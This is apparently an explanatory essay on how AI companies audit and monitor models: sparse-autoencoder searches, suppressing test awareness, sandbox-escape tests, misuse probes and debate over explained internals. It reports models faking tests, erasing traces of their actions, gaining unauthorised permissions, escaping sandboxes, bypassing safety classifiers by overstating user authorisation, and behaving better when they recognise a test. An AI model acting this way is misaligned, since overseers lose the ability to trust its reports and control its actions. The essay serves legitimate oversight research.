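The safer response is to use the alarm to look for a cause. If the agent learned to fake tests because some tasks rewarded it, the developer can fix those tasks so that faked tests get no reward, whether or not the monitor would have caught them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for this kind of repair, through reviews of training data and changes to the graders. The developer can then retrain from a version of the agent that predates the fault. Because the new training doesn't reward lower detector scores, a lower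 score is evidence that the repair worked.

The same response suits a model that fails a screening audit. The developer can withhold the model and train another with the suspected cause removed. This puts only mild selection pressure on the audit, provided that the developer counts the failures and doesn't keep adjusting the training until a model passes. A second detector that played no part in these decisions can then make the final check.

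The developer also needs some evidence collected without a detector, such as a review of randomly chosen edits. Penalties based on a random sample are equally likely to apply to fakes that the monitor catches and fakes that it misses, so they don't train the agent to favor either kind. But if the agent fakes one edit in a thousand, a reviewer has to read about a thousand edits to find each fake, so random review works much better for common faults than for rare ones.

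## Release audits and live monitoring at AI companies

AI companies test a model as a whole before releasing it, and many publish the results in a *system card*, a long report on how they trained and tested the model. Once people are using the model, companies monitor the requests it receives and the actions it takes. They use activations for both testing and monitoring, though so far mostly to supplement evidence from behaviour.

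### What Anthropic looks for inside a model

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced a method for searching a model's internals that the company reused for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The auditors began with a list of worrying concepts, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. For each concept, they compared texts that differed in it and picked out the sparse autoencoder features that responded. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training, kept those where a feature's activation was above its 99th percentile, grouped similar ones and read them.

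Filtering transcripts this way makes rare behaviour much easier to find. If the model deceives someone in one transcript out of 10,000, a person reading at random would have to read about 10,000 transcripts to find each case. If the right concept on the auditors' list ranks every deceptive transcript in its top 1%, that person needs to read only about 100. But a percentile filter returns the same number of transcripts whether or not anything is wrong, so the auditors can't use that number to estimate how often the model deceives. They may also miss an objective that matches none of the concepts on their list.

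The search found two cases where early versions of Mythos Preview had removed traces of their own actions. In one, the model had found a way to gain permissions that nobody had given it. Anthropic reported in June that a later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

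The auditors could already see those actions in the transcripts. The internals added evidence about whether the model had made a mistake or knowingly broken a rule, which affects the remedy. If a coding agent deletes a database because it misread its permissions, clearer permissions should help. If it understood them and deleted the database anyway, the developer has to change its training or take away its access. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an entry for transgression might become active whenever the text concerns a forbidden action, much as the probe for high-stakes conversations reacted to the word "emergency". Steering could test this by weakening the entry. If that changed how often the model broke rules, it would show that the entry affects behavior and doesn't only track the topic.

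### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A release audit is informative only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy*, reported in 2025 that the model recognised many simulated scenarios as tests and would "generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model Anthropic released in November expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

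A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more written comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. But auditors found signs of test awareness in the model's activations in about 29% of transcripts, including some where its reasoning never mentioned testing.

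A simple calculation shows how much this could distort an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share s of the tests, auditors will observe

observed rate = (1 − s) × m

With s at 29%, the true rate is 1.4 times the observed rate, a fairly small error for a risk assessment. However, models recognise some tests more often than others. Mythos Preview expressed its clearest written suspicions mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one where the prompt claimed that a misaligned AI had stolen the model. If a model recognised 95% of the tests for a serious kind of misconduct, the true rate would be 20 times the observed rate.

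Anthropic's auditors therefore tried to reduce the awareness itself. They steer the model away from a direction v that marks situations it treats as tests, and then run the behavioural tests again:

h′ = h − αv

where α controls the strength of the change. Chen and colleagues' developer needed an agent that could not tell the real task from a test. Suppressing the representation leaves the test as it is and tries to stop the model from acting on the difference.

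Suppressing the representation made Mythos Preview do somewhat worse on measures of alignment. It also made Opus 4.7 more deceptive, with a sharper increase than in any previous generation. Anthropic described this as moderately concerning and released Opus 4.7.

An increase like this is evidence that recognising the test had been improving the model's conduct, but it doesn't show why. The model may have been behaving well in order to pass, or the test may have reminded it of its ethical principles, a possibility that Anthropic raised for Sonnet 4.5. The difference matters a great deal to an auditor judging the model's type, since only the first explanation involves an aim that the model is protecting. Both explanations give equal reason to expect worse behaviour after release than in the test, because a user's ordinary request won't look like a test and so will neither put the model on its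 guard nor remind it of its principles.

Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to tests. Suppose misconduct rises from 2% to 5% of transcripts when auditors subtract v, and to 4% when they subtract a random direction of the same size. Most of the increase would then come from disturbing the model, leaving only about one percentage point to attribute to test awareness. Auditors also need a large sample. With 1,000 transcripts per condition, a rise from 2% to 5% is very unlikely to be chance, but with 100 it easily could be.

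If behaviour didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might behave equally well when it believes a situation is real, or it might still recognise the test through another representation that v doesn't capture. To rule out the second explanation, auditors would need a separate measure of whether the model still recognised the test. Asking the model is a poor measure, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

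### How the evidence affected the risk rating

Anthropic gives each model an overall rating for the risk that misalignment leads to catastrophic harm. The table lists these ratings alongside the results of a test that Anthropic reported with Mythos 5.2. The test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code. In most scenarios, the model could solve its task only by getting out of the sandbox. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials outside the sandbox.

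| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk | Used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Very low | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Low | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Low | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Low | 3.1% |

The rating got worse while the behaviour in this test improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains the change from "very low" to "low" by greater uncertainty, after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore changed because of what models had done, not because of a test score or a reading of internals. Consistent with this, the card's analyses of internals appear in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is, next to a check for sandbagging. Anthropic treats them as a test of whether it can believe the behavioural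 evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", although the model had done very well in behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but it acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

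These labels are coarse. Anthropic (2026) first rated Mythos 5's risk as "low" in the summary of its card, then corrected this to "very low" about two weeks later to match the detailed section. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compared the model with one the company had already rated and reported no new concerning alignment properties. This kind of comparison carries over any error in the earlier rating.

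Sandbox escapes fell from 39% to about 3% in five months. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, since with 1,800 scenarios each has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test more often than the other models did, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It may therefore have escaped less often partly because it suspected it was being tested. Repeating the sandbox scenarios with test awareness suppressed would be a direct way to measure this effect.

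Readings of model internals could in principle have changed a release decision. A finding that Mythos 5.1 protected a hidden goal would presumably have mattered more than any incident. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after a result it found moderately concerning, and outsiders can't tell how much worse the result would have had to be to change the decision.

### What outsiders have checked

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1. Outside checks exist, but they mostly cover a different question.

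METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access through an API, the interface customers' programs use to send requests, and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR was unpaid and drafted the summary of its evaluation itself, which Anthropic could then review and edit. The summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Ordinary API access returns text but not activations, so an evaluator with only that access could not have repeated Anthropic's white-box analysis.

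Coverage was somewhat wider for Mythos 5.2, which METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Frontier Design all tested before release. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the November model and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remains low. He thinks such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", in that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, which is usually good. He disagreed with a separate decision about whether the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A review like his can check whether conclusions follow from the published evidence, but not whether that evidence is correct.

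### Monitors that watch the user

Unlike the audits, the probes that companies run on live traffic are mostly meant to detect people trying to misuse a model, for instance to write malicious software. In those cases the hidden action is the user's, and the model may have nothing to conceal.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind put into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because a security engineer defending a network asks for much the same things as an attacker. The published study covers only what the user sends and leaves monitoring of the model's answers to future work.

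Long inputs caused the most trouble. A user might paste in a whole codebase with a few harmful lines in the middle. The researchers had been using attention probes, which take a weighted average of the token scores and learn to give more weight to the tokens that matter. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens each get about 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. They make up 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in a prompt of 100,000, where the ordinary text dominates the average.

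Training the probe on long prompts would help, but the researchers found that it made training more than ten times as expensive, so they changed the probe instead. One version, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum, so each part of the probe uses the highest-scoring token however long the prompt is. Another averages over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd word is less likely to trigger it.

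The probe can classify the clear cases, and a language model then reads only the requests whose probe scores fall between two thresholds, as in McKenzie and colleagues' combined monitor.

The probes alone did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading every request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Because the probes cost so little, almost all of that money is spent on the requests passed to Flash, which would be about 2% of all requests if they are of typical length.

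The study's main measure of error is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms about ordinary traffic. This weighting suits a product with a very large number of harmless users, but the result is not a false-positive rate. The researchers made the tests harder than usual by taking all the test data from different kinds of traffic than the training data. Their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

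Adaptive attackers are a serious problem because they can keep rewording a harmful request. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeded. The company can close an account that sets off repeated alarms, which is a real loss to the user, but a developer has no such remedy against its own model.

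Anthropic's second-generation *constitutional classifiers*, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in 2026, have a similar design. The name refers to the written rules about permitted and forbidden content from which Anthropic generates the training examples. A first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a classifier that uses more compute examines the suspicious ones, reading the user's request and the model's answer together. Linear probes on the model's activations supply part of the evidence. The researchers report that the system used one-fortieth of the compute of their baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. If only ten exchanges in a million were real attacks, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

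The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos for approved organisations and Fable for everyone else. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model can answer instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An honest user who sets off a false alarm then still gets an answer from a capable model, so Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms for each real attack. A developer could respond the same way when a monitor flags the model itself rather than the user, provided that the developer trusts the older model more.

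Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. The count alone doesn't show whether there were fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. For Mythos, an organisation applies to a verification programme, and Anthropic decides once whether to trust it with fewer restrictions. This is type screening applied to customers, and those approved avoid many of the alarms that action monitoring would raise about their work.

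### Monitors that watch the model

Companies also monitor models for misconduct. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

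The coding agent that fakes a test to get a bug report closed would fit the same description. Its motive is harmless in a sense, but a model that treats a permission check as an obstacle may do so again when more is at stake. The 0.01% also counts only the workarounds the monitor noticed. If it caught half of them, the true rate would be twice as high. This correction doesn't work for strategic deception, where the count was zero, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. To estimate how much deception its monitoring might have missed, Anthropic would need to know how well that monitoring detects deception.

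According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These abilities are not evidence that the model wants to hide anything, but they make a lack of detected misbehavior less reassuring.

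In July 2026, OpenAI paused an internal model built for long-running tasks after it misbehaved, then restored it with monitoring of its sequences of actions. In September, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than its predecessor in alignment tests. Neither decision is known to have relied on evidence from the models' internals.

When a model works for hours, it makes sense to monitor the sequence of steps, because each step can look innocent on its own. A coding agent might read a configuration file, copy a password from it and open a network connection, all of which honest agents sometimes do. Suppose each step is 1.5 times as likely from an agent that is leaking data as from an honest one, and the steps are independent evidence. If one task in 10,000 involves a leak, the probability of a leak is still below 1 in 6,000 after one step, but it rises to about 1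 in 170 after ten steps and 25% after twenty. A monitor that judged each step separately would never have enough evidence to raise an alarm.

A company using a model internally can also restrict what it can access, stop it at any moment and have staff review what it did, so monitoring may reduce the expected harm enough to make the model's work worthwhile. A public release gives the model to customers who have less time and expertise to check it. The faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra make checking harder still, because the tests found that users can't trust the model's account of its own work. However, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI weighed the decisions in this way.

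OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor model, became less informative to monitors, which weakens one of the main sources of evidence for both responses. A monitor of action sequences still has access to the commands the model runs, but it will have more difficulty distinguishing a careless step from a deliberate one. Reading the model's activations could help with this if researchers can show that it works on current models.

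### Whether a release should depend on explained internals

So far, no company is known to withhold a model until it can explain the model's internals. Some people think companies should, at least for sensitive uses such as medicine or credit. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that internals provide useful evidence but argues that permission to deploy should rest instead on *calibrated verification*, meaning outside checks on a specific use of the model, with a way to withdraw permission later.

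Konrad and colleagues want permission to be given for particular uses of a model rather than for the model as a whole. Their first reason is that a model's ability varies between similar tasks. In a field experiment, consultants did better on many tasks with AI, but on one complex task, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. A company could not have used a general explanation of the model to work out which tasks to hand over.

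The second reason comes from how societies treat human experts. Nobody has a theory of what goes on in a surgeon's brain when she decides where to cut. A hospital lets her operate because she has passed exams, others watch her results, patients can sue, and a board can take away her licence. On this view, people who demand a mechanistic explanation from AI are applying a different kind of standard from the usual one, not a stricter version of it.

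They turn this into a checklist with six parts. A deployment needs a defined domain, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and rules for withdrawing it. Each part scores 1 if it is present and documented, and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

V = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

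A company that let its coding agent fix bugs in one product, with tests, reviewers, logs, a responsible manager and a complaints process, would score 1 on five parts of the checklist. If it had no rule for when to withdraw the agent, its overall score would be 0, even though its average would be 0.83. It would not have permission under the checklist until it wrote that rule. An overall score of 1 allows a deployment to be considered but does not require anyone to approve it.

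For the coding agent's faked tests, this is probably a better basis for a decision than an account of the network's internals. Reviewers can recognise a fake, faults in one product stay fairly contained, and the company can withdraw the agent after a few confirmed cases. This approach is less reliable for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a check. A surgeon who operated well only during examinations would soon have a bad record, but an agent waiting for one critical opportunity could keep a perfect record until it acted, when it would be too late to withdraw it.

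Konrad and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and they concede that models can undermine checks based on observation if they recognise tests. They propose involving a wider range of evaluators, who publish their disagreements. This helps when evaluators make different mistakes, but much less when the model recognises all of them as evaluators, because they all then see the same good behaviour.

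The best reply to their argument starts from that weakness. Verification is calibrated only if test results predict results in use, which depends partly on whether the model has noticed the test. Anthropic tried to measure this in its suppression experiments. Internals would then support the outside checks, a smaller role than providing the full explanation that Konrad and colleagues reject, but a larger one than being one source of evidence among several.

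Some of the evidence in *The Open-Box Fallacy* also supports this reply. In one clinical study, information about a hazard was detectable in a model's internals 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. Konrad and colleagues take this gap as a sign that understanding a model may not lead to better outputs. But it is a reason to monitor the internals, since they contained a warning that the output left out. The researchers also report that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of the device's performance after release. If the monitoring that their approach depends on is this rare even in medicine, developers can't yet count on it to catch what a release audit misses.

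Nobody can meet the stronger demand that a large model's internals be fully explained before release. The readings now available are also hard to calibrate, because experiments with planted objectives show very little about how often the readings give false alarms on models without hidden objectives.
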